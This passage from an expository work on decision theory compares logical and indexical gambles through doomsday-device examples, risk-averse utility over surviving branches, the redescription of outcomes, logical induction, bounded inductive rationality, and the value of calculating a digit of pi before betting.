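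The square-root agent prefers the indexical coin because it values the first quarter of the branch weight as much as the other three quarters together. It would even choose a photon device that spares only 30 percent of the branches over an even logical chance of sparing all of them, since √0.3 is about 0.55 and the logical gamble's expected utility is 0.5. An inhabitant who doesn't know which branch she is in would then have a 30 percent chance of survival instead of 50 percent.

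An agent that cares only whether at least one branch survives is more extreme. It would rather face a photon device that ends the Earth in 99.9 percent of the branch weight than a digit device with a 1 percent chance of ending it everywhere. Its utility jumps as soon as m rises above zero, which the continuity axiom allows because it concerns mixtures of lotteries. An agent that cares only whether at least 60 percent of the branches survive would instead prefer the logical coin, which has an even chance of meeting that threshold, because the indexical coin is certain to miss it.

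An agent with a threshold can prefer different coins at different odds, so a single choice reveals little about its general preference. An agent that cares only whether at least 40 percent of the branches survive prefers the indexical coin when the chance of survival is 50 percent. At 30 percent it prefers the logical coin, because a sure share of 30 percent is worthless to it. An agent prefers the indexical gamble at every chance of survival strictly between 0 and 1 only if its utility at each such share p is higher than p (on a scale from 0 to 1). Every strictly concave utility function has this property, because its graph lies above the straight line between its endpoints.

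The function m² is convex, so each further bit of surviving weight adds more utility than the one before. A possible reason to value survival this way comes from a participant in an online discussion of logical and indexical risks, who saw something noble in a plan under which all the worlds succeed or fail together. A plan that succeeds in 70 percent of the worlds instead treats the other 30 percent as acceptable losses. The participant thought one could make a moral case for either plan.

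There is a more formal motive for convexity in the study of public safety. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who wants to balance risks fairly between individuals must have a risk-prone utility function over the number of deaths. Two people are enough to see why. Suppose that one of them is certain to die and the other is safe, so there is exactly one death. If they instead face independent risks of one half each, there are no deaths with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Preferring the fairer arrangement requires

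¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) > v(1),

where v(n) is the utility of n deaths. This simplifies to v(0) + v(2) > 2v(1), which means that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Garrabrant's judgment about universes is the reverse. It resembles what Keeney calls catastrophe aversion, which the same paper shows to conflict with equity.

A reply in the same journal, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. The results suggest that most people prefer the certain loss, as catastrophe aversion implies. This modestly supports the idea that concave utility is common, although the stakes were single lives and some of the population always survived. The case for equity is also weaker with the doomsday coins than in the two-person example, since an inhabitant who does not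 know her group has an even chance of survival under either coin.

The preference can also reverse when the gamble is over harms. An online essay that recommends leaving one's remaining uncertainty indexical adds that some people want "utopia somewhere but hell nowhere". Suppose a coin decides whether a hell exists, and utility is −1 if any branch contains one and 0 otherwise. The indexical coin yields −1 for certain, while the logical coin has an expected utility of −½. An agent with this utility function prefers the logical coin for hells, even if it prefers the indexical coin for utopias.

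### Correlation across branches

The formula depends only on the possible values of m and their probabilities, not on whether the uncertainty is logical or indexical. A concave u therefore favours any gamble that keeps m close to its average. A commenter on the online essay pointed out that if utility is concave in the number of surviving worlds, the agent should prefer risks that are decorrelated across worlds, and that making some risks logical and others indexical is only one way to decorrelate them.

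The commenter's point is easy to check with the earlier case of planets whose doomsday devices each depend on a different digit of pi. Let m be the share of planets that survive. With two planets, there is a 1/4 chance that both are lost, a 1/2 chance that one survives and a 1/4 chance that both do. The square-root agent's expected utility is then ½ × 0.707 + ¼ × 1, or about 0.604. It rises as the number of planets grows:

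| Planets, each with its own digit | Expected value of √m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 | 0.707 |

If a separate digit of pi decides the fate of each of the thousand planets, the logical gamble is worth almost exactly as much as a guaranteed half of them. Every digit is still a logical fact, so the improvement must come from the lower correlation between the planets' fates. An ordinary coin toss that decides the fate of all thousand planets is as bad as a single digit of pi that does so.

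Knowing whether a gamble is logical or indexical still helps to predict how its outcomes correlate across branches, because a gamble on a single digit must turn out the same way in every branch and an indexical gamble cannot. One of Garrabrant's readers questioned this in a comment that the reader later withdrew. If the right theory of the multiverse includes logically inconsistent universes, the digit is odd in some and even in others, so the digit device would leave a mixture of survivors and casualties, as the photon device does.

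In practice, the correlation can be hard to judge. The essay compares two strategies for saving the world, each with a 70 percent chance of success. One works if a certain theorem is true, the other if somebody has a certain clever idea. The essay favours the clever idea because whether someone has it seems to depend more on quantum events. If somebody has the idea in exactly 70 percent of the branch weight, the square-root agent scores that strategy at √0.7, or about 0.84, and the theorem at 0.7. But the idea may be within reach of the people working on the problem in every branch, or in none, in which case the two strategies are almost equally correlated and the advantage disappears.

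### The puppy objection

Many risk-averse utility functions imply indifference to the type of coin when the harm is a kicked puppy. The reader who stopped caring about the type of coin in that case took their indifference as evidence that Garrabrant's example was about anthropics (reasoning about one's own existence as an observer) instead of risk aversion, but risk aversion could also explain it.

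Suppose that utility is the square root of the total value in all the branches. Let the total be 1 if nobody kicks a puppy, and let a kick in every branch lower it by a tiny amount ε. The indexical coin then leaves a total of 1 − ε/2, and the logical coin leaves either 1 or 1 − ε. For small x, √(1 − x) is approximately 1 − x/2 − x²/8, so the indexical coin has the higher expected utility by about ε²/32. A kick in every branch lowers utility by about ε/2, so the advantage is only about ε/16 of that loss. If ε is a billionth, this is one part in sixteen billion, which is too small to notice. Similarly, a person with $10,000 whose utility is the square root of her wealth would pay less than a thousandth of a cent to replace an even chance of losing a dollar with a sure loss of 50 cents.

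An agent with linear utility is exactly indifferent about the puppy, and so is one that cares only whether some branch survives. The reader's reaction is therefore evidence only against a utility function that is strongly curved for every harm, however small. For instance, an agent that valued the share of puppy-free branches by its square root, separately from everything else, would prefer the indexical coin for puppies as much as for planets.

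The reader also moved closer to indifference when the end of the world was painful for everyone. This fits a utility function that is concave in survival and linear in suffering, such as √m − 9(1 − m). The suffering term lowers the expected utility of both coins by 4.5, so the indexical coin is still ahead by 0.207. But the difference in utility between total survival and total loss is now 10 instead of 1, so a logical coin would need only a 52 percent chance of survival to match the indexical one, down from 70.7 percent.

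In the reader's remaining variation, there is a 1 percent indexical chance that the world carries on after the device has fired. The worst value of m is then 0.01 instead of 0, and the indexical coin leaves a share of 0.505. The square-root agent's expected utilities are about 0.71 for the indexical coin and 0.55 for the logical one, so the gap between them shrinks by only about a fifth. With the steeper function m<sup>0.1</sup>, the gap falls from 0.43 to 0.12, and for an agent that only needs one branch to survive, it falls to zero. The reader reported moving towards indifference here too, which suggests a utility function that rises very steeply near zero. Such a function would explain, without appealing to anthropics, why the preference seemed to depend on all of one's copies disappearing.

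The puppy calculation also weakens the case for the doomsday preference. Many-worlds physics presumably includes branches that separated from ours long ago, in which nobody built the device. Those branches survive whichever coin the device uses, so if they count towards m, the digit device can never reduce m to zero. If the device exists in every branch, an agent with a square-root function is indifferent between the indexical coin and a logical gamble with a 70.7 percent chance of survival. That figure drops to 54.3 percent if the device exists in half the branch weight, and to 50.7 percent if it exists in a tenth. An agent that needs only one surviving branch is indifferent between the coins as soon as any branch lacks the device.

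A participant in another online discussion described a similar effect. In the example, an agent's utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips in the multiverse plus the logarithm of the number of staples. If the agent is the only possible source of both, it has a reason to make some of each. But the multiverse probably contains other sources, in which case the agent does best to find out which item is scarcer and make only that.

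An agent can keep a strong preference for the indexical coin by letting m count only the branches that descend from its present situation. Expected utility theory permits this. The agent then cares about its own world's descendants separately from everything that exists elsewhere, much as a person might care separately about her own country. But the argument about losing "all of the universes" no longer applies to such an agent, because most of the universes may never have been at risk.

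### An attitude to risk or a taste for outcomes

Garrabrant lists the doomsday example under risk aversion, but his reason for the preference compares two sure losses, everything and half of everything, and doesn't involve chance. His reason is like that of the coffee drinker in the previous section who could not tolerate a second cup, rather than the one who did not want to risk going without.

The two attitudes are easy to confuse here because both favour the indexical coin. The square-root agent favours it because the second half of the branches adds less utility than the first. An agent that values all branches equally but uses Buchak's formula, with r(p) = p², also favours it, but is not maximising expected utility. For this agent, the indexical coin has a sure value of 1/2, while the logical coin's 50 percent chance of an improvement from 0 to 1 is worth only 1/4.

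We can distinguish the two agents by offering each a guaranteed increase in the surviving share, either from 0 to 25 percent or from 75 to 100 percent. The square-root agent gains 0.5 from the first change and 0.13 from the second, so it would sacrifice much more for the first. Buchak's agent would sacrifice the same amount for each. With indexical gambles, this tests only the agents' tastes, because an agent that counts every branch sees no risk in such gambles.

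Perhaps the agent has neither of these motives and simply likes certainty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows for this by including the risk in the description of the outcome, so that a loss becomes "a loss, after taking an avoidable risk". This keeps the agent within expected utility theory, but von Neumann's method can no longer measure its utilities. That method compares outcomes with lotteries over other outcomes, and an outcome that includes "without taking any risk" cannot be a prize in a lottery. Utility that depends only on m avoids the problem. "Half the branches survive" can be a prize in a logical lottery, so the 70.7 percent in the table is a meaningful measurement.

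### The same arithmetic with different outcomes

The square-root agent's calculation matches the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent applies a function φ to its expected utility within each logical possibility before averaging over the possibilities. If each copy's local payoff is 1 if it survives and 0 if it does not, the expected payoff within each logical possibility equals the share of copies that survive. With √ for φ, the photon device scores √½, or 0.707, and the digit device scores ½√0 + ½√1, or 0.5, as in the second row of the table of utility functions.

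If the outcomes are local payoffs, an agent that reasons this way violates expected utility theory, because it ranks one device above the other even though both give it an even chance of survival. The same agent conforms to the theory if the outcomes are shares of surviving branches, because φ is then the utility function u. Klibanoff and colleagues built a similar distinction into their axioms. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility when it bets on which probabilities are correct. Ambiguity aversion then means being more risk averse in those bets than in ordinary lotteries.

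Klibanoff and colleagues note that in the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion, an agent considers only the worst of the candidate probabilities. When choosing between branches, such an agent would prefer the certain survival of 1 percent of them to a 99 percent logical chance of saving them all. It would also see a 99 percent logical chance as no better than a 1 percent chance, because the worst case under both is total loss. Even the agent that needs only one surviving branch would prefer the 99 percent chance to the 1 percent chance.

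In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the same shift in Ellsberg's problem. They lay out the uncertainty as a grid, with the possible compositions of the urn as columns and the numbers on the balls as rows. If every cell is a state and the outcomes are sums of money, typical preferences violate the sure-thing principle. The violation disappears if each composition is a state and its outcome is the whole column, which lists what each ball would pay.

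For the doomsday device, the columns are "odd" and "even" and the rows are the photon's two results. Each column specifies the world-level outcome, which is what happens in both groups of branches. The sure-thing principle then applies to events such as "the digit is odd", but not to "the photon reflects", because the photon both reflects and passes through in the world the agent is evaluating.

Someone draws only one ball from the urn, so the rest of the column lists things that might have happened. Under the many-worlds interpretation, however, both rows are real. This gives the agent a reason other than wanting to rescue an axiom to treat the column as an outcome.

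### Does redescribing the outcomes empty the theory?

Decision theorists worried about the freedom to redescribe outcomes long before anyone applied it to branches. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that after such a change "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also cite Amos Tversky's objection that if consequences can always be reinterpreted to satisfy the axioms, the theory neither describes behaviour nor guides it. A participant in an online discussion of quantum gambles raised a version of this worry. The participant allowed that people may assign extra disutility to certain death, but argued that they should then include it in the expected utility calculation, which they almost never do. In the participant's view, they use many worlds to rationalise intuitions they already had.

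The philosopher John Broome answers by restricting when a redescription is legitimate. A theorist should treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. By this standard, "$100 from a photon" and "$100 from a digit" are the same outcome unless the bettor can say why the source of her money should matter. A world in which half the branches survive is different from one in which all or none do. Even an agent with linear utility has a preference between them, so the distinction does not assume that u is concave. Broome's principle thus permits outcomes that include the surviving share, but it does not determine how much each share is worth.

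Baccelli and Mongin object that the word "rational" in the principle is ambiguous. It could mean that the preference is coherent with the agent's other attitudes, or that the agent has good reasons for it. They also endorse James Dreier's criticism that someone may not have the preference that would make her choices rational, so her apparent violation might be real. For example, if she chooses the photon device because she dislikes arithmetic, we cannot defend her choice with a theory about the value of branches.

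Her other choices can provide evidence of what she values. Suppose she considers saving a quarter of the branches for certain as good as an even logical chance of saving all or none. If she maximises expected utility over m, she must then be indifferent between an even logical chance of saving a quarter or all of the branches and a 75 percent logical chance of saving all, otherwise none. An agent who disliked any risk of saving none might prefer the first gamble, and no utility function over m could fit both of her answers. The theory therefore still rules out some patterns of choice, as long as she does not redescribe the outcomes after each one.

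Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that no restriction is necessary. If an agent prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference, Broome's principle implies that its utility function must give x and y the same value, so the agent violates expected utility theory whenever it pays to get x. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that the agent acts sensibly on an irrational desire. On this view, the theory connects goals and beliefs to choices, and criticising goals belongs to other parts of philosophy. The person who pays more for the photon bet on $100 then obeys the theory, and her critics have to explain why she is wrong to prefer money won that way.

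The doomsday preference depends less on this permissive view than the bet does. Schwarz mentions a natural way to specify outcomes, popular in ethics, on which the outcome of an act is the complete world that would result from it. If many worlds is true, a complete world includes every branch, so the outcome already includes the surviving share m. If there is only one branch, m is 0 or 1 under both coins, and the agent is indifferent between them whatever the shape of u.

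## How can an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts?

In the comparisons so far, the agent gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2, which a logically omniscient agent cannot do. A logically omniscient agent knows whether a $100 bet on "odd" will win, so no bet on a photon with an even chance of winning can match it. Likewise, its expected utility from a doomsday device wired to the digit is either u(0) or u(1), not their average. The choice between matched gambles therefore arises only for agents that are not logically omniscient, and it requires an account of what probabilities those agents should have.

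### Why the axioms leave no room for doubt

Two rules of probability theory create the problem. Every logical truth has a probability of 1, and if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every case in which A does. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply these rules to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and theorems follow from any premise at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. Hence

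P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the digit is a 7),

and an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim has a probability of 0.

The problem looks much the same in Savage's framework of states and acts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use the example of the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. The weather may differ from state to state, but this digit is 2 in every state, so a bet on any other value always loses.

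An agent that breaks the rules of probability can be offered bets that together lose it money in every state. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti imagined a bookie who sets a price for each ticket and must then buy or sell as many as a gambler wants at that price. The bookie's prices are incoherent if some set of trades gives the gambler a profit in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they all come from a single probability function. Suppose the bookie charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every state, so a gambler who buys the ticket always gains 50 cents and the bookie's prices are incoherent.

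The philosopher Ellery Eells observed that de Finetti's test is a harsh standard. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise his point in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the gambler only needs to know one logical fact that the bookie doesn't. The test therefore counts anyone who is unsure of any theorem as irrational.

Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

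The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage's essay in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. He proposed to hold agents only to the implications that they have recognised, so the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only once the agent has established that A implies B. Someone who has not calculated the digit may then give "it is a 7" a probability of 1/10, and has to revise this after calculating it.

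Hacking's proposal fits how people bet, but Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how much of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices it preserves. A bookie who charges 80 cents for "odd" and 80 cents for "even" could say he had not noticed that only one can be true. The later proposals are all attempts to permit ignorance about the digit without excusing such mistakes.

### Worlds that only look possible

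In the 1970s, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a model of someone's knowledge should include logically impossible worlds if she has not recognised that they are impossible. If she has not calculated the digit, the model includes a world in which it is odd and a world in which it is even. One of these is impossible, but she cannot tell which. The table of bets on the photon and the digit therefore keeps all four states, including the two that a logically omniscient agent would strike out. She can give each state a probability of 1/4 and calculate expected utilities as usual.

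Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences but took the set of states as given. In 1999, the economist Barton Lipman derived the states from preferences as well, and they can include impossible ones. An agent that is not logically omniscient can then still count as maximising expected utility. Lipman's conditions on preferences are weak, so his result covers many agents but gives little guidance on which probabilities are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they would be suspicious of a reasoner that was almost sure, for no reason, that the googolth digit of pi is a 9. Allowing impossible states does not by itself explain what is wrong with that reasoner.

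Both proposals treat an impossible world as a state like any other, so the earlier proof against source preference still applies. An agent that gives "odd" and "reflects" a probability of 1/2 each must be indifferent between the two $100 bets, even though half of the states in its calculation are impossible. Giving up logical omniscience does not by itself justify paying more for the photon bet. Justifying that requires either a further departure from expected utility theory, like the function φ in the smooth ambiguity model, or outcomes that include what happens to other copies.

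Impossible worlds need some logical limits. Without any, the digit is both odd and even in some of them, and the bookie who charges 80 cents for each is coherent again. In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber required coherence only for the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He treated "the digit is odd" as a single unit, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, but the probabilities of "odd" and "not odd" must add up to 1. In 2004, another philosopher, Haim Gaifman, restricted the rules of deduction, so that a proof connecting two sentences does not automatically give them the same probability.

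Seidenfeld and colleagues think both schemes still require too much, because what a real person fails to notice need not follow any such line. Someone can miss a contradiction that involves only "and", "or" and "not" if the sentence is long enough. They also object that neither scheme includes a theory of how to act on the probabilities. The schemes also permit too much, since a rule that lets an agent give the digit a probability of 1/2 also lets it give 0.99.

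### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that doubt about mathematics is incoherent, and they measure how incoherent it is. Rounding a set of probabilities to two decimal places can make them incoherent, and so can rounding them to ten, but the second error is much smaller. Their measure divides the loss that a gambler can force on a bookie by the amount the bookie has at stake. Suppose a bookie pays 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 tickets on three events, exactly one of which must happen. He spends $1.50 on tickets that together return $1, so he loses 50 cents of the $1.50 he put at risk, a rate of one third.

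For a price p on a single mathematical claim, one version of the measure is |c − p|, where c is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the digit is odd, a price of 50 cents for "odd" has a degree of incoherence of 0.5, and a price of 90 cents has a degree of 0.1. If the digit is even, the degrees are 0.5 and 0.9. A price of 50 cents therefore has the best worst case. But an agent that thinks "odd" and "even" equally likely expects a degree of ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, whatever p is. The measure thus gives such an agent a reason to settle on 1/2 only if it cares about the worst case rather than the average.

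Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example of how an agent can learn a mathematical fact without proving it. A statistician knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not what comes next. She draws a circle and a square inside it whose corners touch the circle. A random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π, or about 0.6366. She treats this ratio as unknown and spreads her probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1, which is incoherent because the ratio is a mathematical constant. After updating by Bayes' rule on 10<sup>16</sup> random points, she is more than 99.9 percent sure that the ratio lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. If it does, the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that her degree of incoherence almost surely falls to zero as the points accumulate. An agent can therefore start with incoherent probabilities and still reason well.

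### A market in mathematical claims

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues relax de Finetti's test. They keep the bookie and the fixed prices, but they count only gamblers who do a limited amount of computing, and a single profitable bet is not enough to show that the bookie's prices are bad.

Each day, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 1/2. A slow theorem prover adds theorems to a public list each day. A trader is an algorithm that reads the prices each day and buys or sells shares at them. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

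The value of a trader's cash and shares depends on which sentences are true, and on any day many sentences are still unsettled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate the value under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the listed theorems do not yet rule out. Many of these assignments are impossible worlds like Hintikka's, and the theorem prover gradually eliminates them. A trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all remaining assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

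Suppose the reasoner offers shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one each day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and gains 50 cents a day forever after, so the reasoner fails the test.

A trader can also exploit prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose that each day the reasoner offers shares in "odd" at 40 cents and "even" at 50 cents for a new digit of pi. A trader that buys one of each pays 90 cents for a pair that must be worth $1. It can repeat this trade with each new digit, so the bookie can no longer excuse his prices as an oversight. But a trader that happens to know one digit can earn only a limited amount from it before the reasoner corrects the price. Logical inductors therefore don't need the logical omniscience that de Finetti's notion of coherence requires of bookies.

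Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem prover. If a trader's orders change continuously with the prices, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one as the days pass, and each day it sets prices at which the merged trader makes no trades. Without continuity, such prices may not exist. Consider the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". A trader that bought it at any price under 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price and always profit. If its orders have to change gradually, there is a price between buying and selling at which it makes no trade.

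In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

### Digits that look random

The theorem prover eventually proves or disproves any given sentence about pi, so the sentence's price goes to $0 or $1. Betting depends on the price before then. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of digits so remote that no efficient trader could compute them in time, and for each digit the sentence that it is a 7. They call such a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true in the long run, and no efficient way of selecting sentences from the list, even one that uses the market prices, yields a different fraction. They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows. If the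 remote digits of pi are pseudorandom, the price of "it is a 7" approaches 10 cents and the price of "it is odd" approaches 50 cents.

Suppose instead that the price of "odd" kept falling below 45 cents. A trader could buy a share each time, holding at most one unsettled share at once to limit its risk. Since no efficient method of selecting digits yields an unusual frequency of odd ones, about half of its shares would pay $1. The trader would gain at least 5 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit, so the reasoner would not be a logical inductor.

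This is a better justification for the probability of 1/2 than having no reason to favour odd or even, since an agent that keeps departing from 1/2 loses money to a simple strategy. But it depends on there being no quick way to predict remote digits. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, to their knowledge, nobody knows whether one can guess the nth digit of pi better than chance in substantially fewer than n steps.

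The price of a single sentence also doesn't show how its truth is correlated with that of other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which one sentence depends on the parity of one remote digit, the next 10 sentences on another, the next 100 on a third, and so on, so the sentences in each block are all true or all false. A reasoner that prices each sentence at 50 cents can look badly wrong after a long run of true ones, but a logical inductor still learns to give each one this price, provided that the digits are hard to predict. The thousand planets of the earlier example have the same structure. The price of "this planet survives" is 50 cents whether all the planets depend on one digit or each depends on its own. An agent with a concave utility function over the surviving share m also has to look at the price of "all thousand planets survive", which should be about 50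 cents if the planets share a digit and almost nothing if they do not.

Logical induction is a poor guide to any single decision. The price eventually approaches 50 cents, but the theory puts no useful limit on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros, which would be no help to someone betting that day. They also point out that their algorithm is extremely slow and cannot focus its computation on the sentence that a decision depends on.

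Oesterheld and colleagues add that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities. To choose between actions, it has to estimate what would happen if it took each one, and trading does not correct its estimates for the actions it does not take. Occasionally choosing at random would solve this, but they do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

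### Learning to bet on pi

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore propose a standard for choices. One of their examples offers a sure reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the googolth binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing accordingly, but an agent that cannot calculate the digit cannot follow this recommendation. Intuitively, such an agent should take the 0.6.

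"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" describes an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each problem, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that recommends an option in each problem and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the total amount by which the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

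Suppose every problem offers a choice between a sure reward x, which may vary, and the reward from a new remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x. This promise always holds, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some point on the agent's estimates are at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they average 0.5 in the tests, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimates must also rise to at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 1/2.

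The agent's estimates therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 1/2. Since it may not overestimate on average, it must earn that much. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of the problems.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version. If an option's rewards look random around a certain average to anyone with the agent's computing power, then the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. A similar result holds for options whose rewards are truly random. The agent thus learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, whether photons or digits of pi determine its outcome.

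Oesterheld and colleagues describe an algorithm for such an agent, in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The highest bidder pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of funds. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can keep bidding. The agent needs only slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Like a logical inductor, it has to learn, and it may make bad bets about digits of pi at first.

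### Rewards and risk aversion

An agent that values lotteries at their expected reward is risk neutral about rewards, but not necessarily about money or surviving branches, because the theory does not specify how rewards depend on them. Suppose the agent can take $40 for certain or a bet that pays $100 if a remote digit is odd. If the reward is the number of dollars divided by 100, the $40 gives a reward of 0.4 and the bet an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent learns to take the bet. If the reward is the square root of the number of dollars, divided by 10, the $40 gives about 0.63 and the bet still 0.5, so the agent learns to take the $40. The theorem applies to both agents, and the second is as risk averse about money as an expected utility maximizer with square-root utility.

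The result does count against some source preferences. The smooth ambiguity agent values dollars linearly, but it values the digit bet at $25 and would take a sure $35 instead. If it did this in every problem of a long series, it would earn $35 each time instead of averaging $50, so it would not be a boundedly rational inductive agent.

However, the agent would make this mistake only if it evaluated each bet separately. Suppose it instead considers a package of 100 such bets, each on a different digit, and applies its square-root utility function to the average payoff. In nearly every logical possibility, about half of the bets win, so the package is worth about $49.87 per bet. Wins on some digits offset losses on others, as with the planets that had separate doomsday devices. An agent can therefore bet on a long series of digits as Oesterheld and colleagues require and still value an isolated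 bet on one digit at $25.

The doomsday device is an isolated gamble, and an agent cannot learn to value it by trial because nobody would survive a failed test. The theory also requires the reward to be specified. If the reward were √m and the choice could somehow be repeated, the agent would learn to prefer the photon device, like the square-root agent of the previous section. If the reward were m, it would have no reason to prefer either device. The theorem allows both attitudes because they differ over what to value, not over the probability of the digit.

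### Calculating before betting

Logical uncertainty can also be reduced by thinking, which can make a digit bet more valuable than a photon bet. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose output the user cannot predict. If she hasn't seen the input, thinking won't help and she has to look. But she may know the input and the program and just not have worked out the result, in which case she can reduce her uncertainty by thinking. The digit of pi is of this second kind, so a bettor may be able to calculate it before she bets.

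Suppose someone offers her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if a certain digit is even. If she buys it blind, she gains $50 or loses $50 with equal probability, so the offer is worth nothing to her on average. If she can first calculate the digit for free, she buys the ticket only if the digit is even. She then gains $50 with a probability of 1/2 and otherwise keeps her money, so the offer is worth

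½ × $50 + ½ × $0 = $25.

She should be willing to pay up to $25 for the calculation. The amount depends on the price of the ticket:

| Ticket price | Value of the offer if blind | Value with a free calculation | Value of calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $40 | $10 |
| $50 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| $80 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Calculating is worth most when she is undecided about buying the ticket. At a price of $20 she would buy it anyway, and the calculation only saves her from wasting the $20 when the digit is odd. At $80 she would otherwise decline, and the calculation lets her make a $20 profit half the time.

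A calculation that may not finish or may give the wrong answer can still have value. If she has only an 80 percent chance of finishing before the offer expires, the option to calculate is worth 80 percent of $25, or $20. If a quick method gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, whether the digit is odd or even, and she buys the $50 ticket only when the method indicates "even", she gains ½ × ($60 − $50) = $5 on average.

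Risk aversion makes little difference to the value of calculating before betting, because the calculation protects a bettor from losing the bet. Someone with $100 whose utility is the square root of her wealth would turn down the $50 ticket if she had to buy it without calculating, but she would pay about $23.40 to calculate first, almost as much as a risk-neutral bettor would.

This answers part of Savage's question about the cost of thinking. Someone who gives the digit a probability of 1/2 can compare the cost of calculating it with the value of knowing it, and she doesn't have to calculate it if the cost is higher. Repeating the 110-day record computation of pi to win $25 would not be worthwhile, but looking up the digit in the published files would be. The comparison is difficult when she doesn't know how long the calculation will take, because estimating that is itself a calculation,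 and she also has to decide how much effort to spend on the estimate. Savage may have suspected a paradox for this reason. Logical induction does not remove the difficulty, because a logical inductor cannot choose what to think about.

The seller may also be able to calculate the digit. If half of all sellers have done so and offer the ticket only when the digit is odd, while the rest always offer it, then an offer is half as likely when the digit is even as when it is odd. An offered ticket therefore has only a 1/3 chance of winning, and a buyer who pays $50 for a ticket that pays $100 loses about $17 on average.

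If a photon has yet to reach the mirror, neither the buyer nor the seller can find out the result in advance. Under the many-worlds interpretation, there is no single result to find out. Buying a $50 ticket on the photon therefore gains the bettor nothing on average, while the chance to buy a $50 ticket on a digit she can check first gains her $25 on average. For this reason alone, she may prefer the digit bet, which is the reverse of Garrabrant's preference and does not require a source preference or a concave utility function. The advantage is even larger with the doomsday device, because people who could calculate the digit before setting up the device would wire it to fire on the other parity, and everyone would survive.

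Two gambles with equal chances at the moment of betting may therefore still differ, because one may come with an option to calculate the answer. This difference disappears if the digit is so remote that nobody could calculate it before the bet is due, like the googolth decimal digit of pi. It also disappears if the photon has already hit the mirror and the result is waiting on a detector that the bettor can check as easily as she could calculate the digit. She can then learn either answer before she bets, although an updateless agent might still give weight to the odds it had before it learned the answer.

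## How does an agent decide when it does not know which copy it is?

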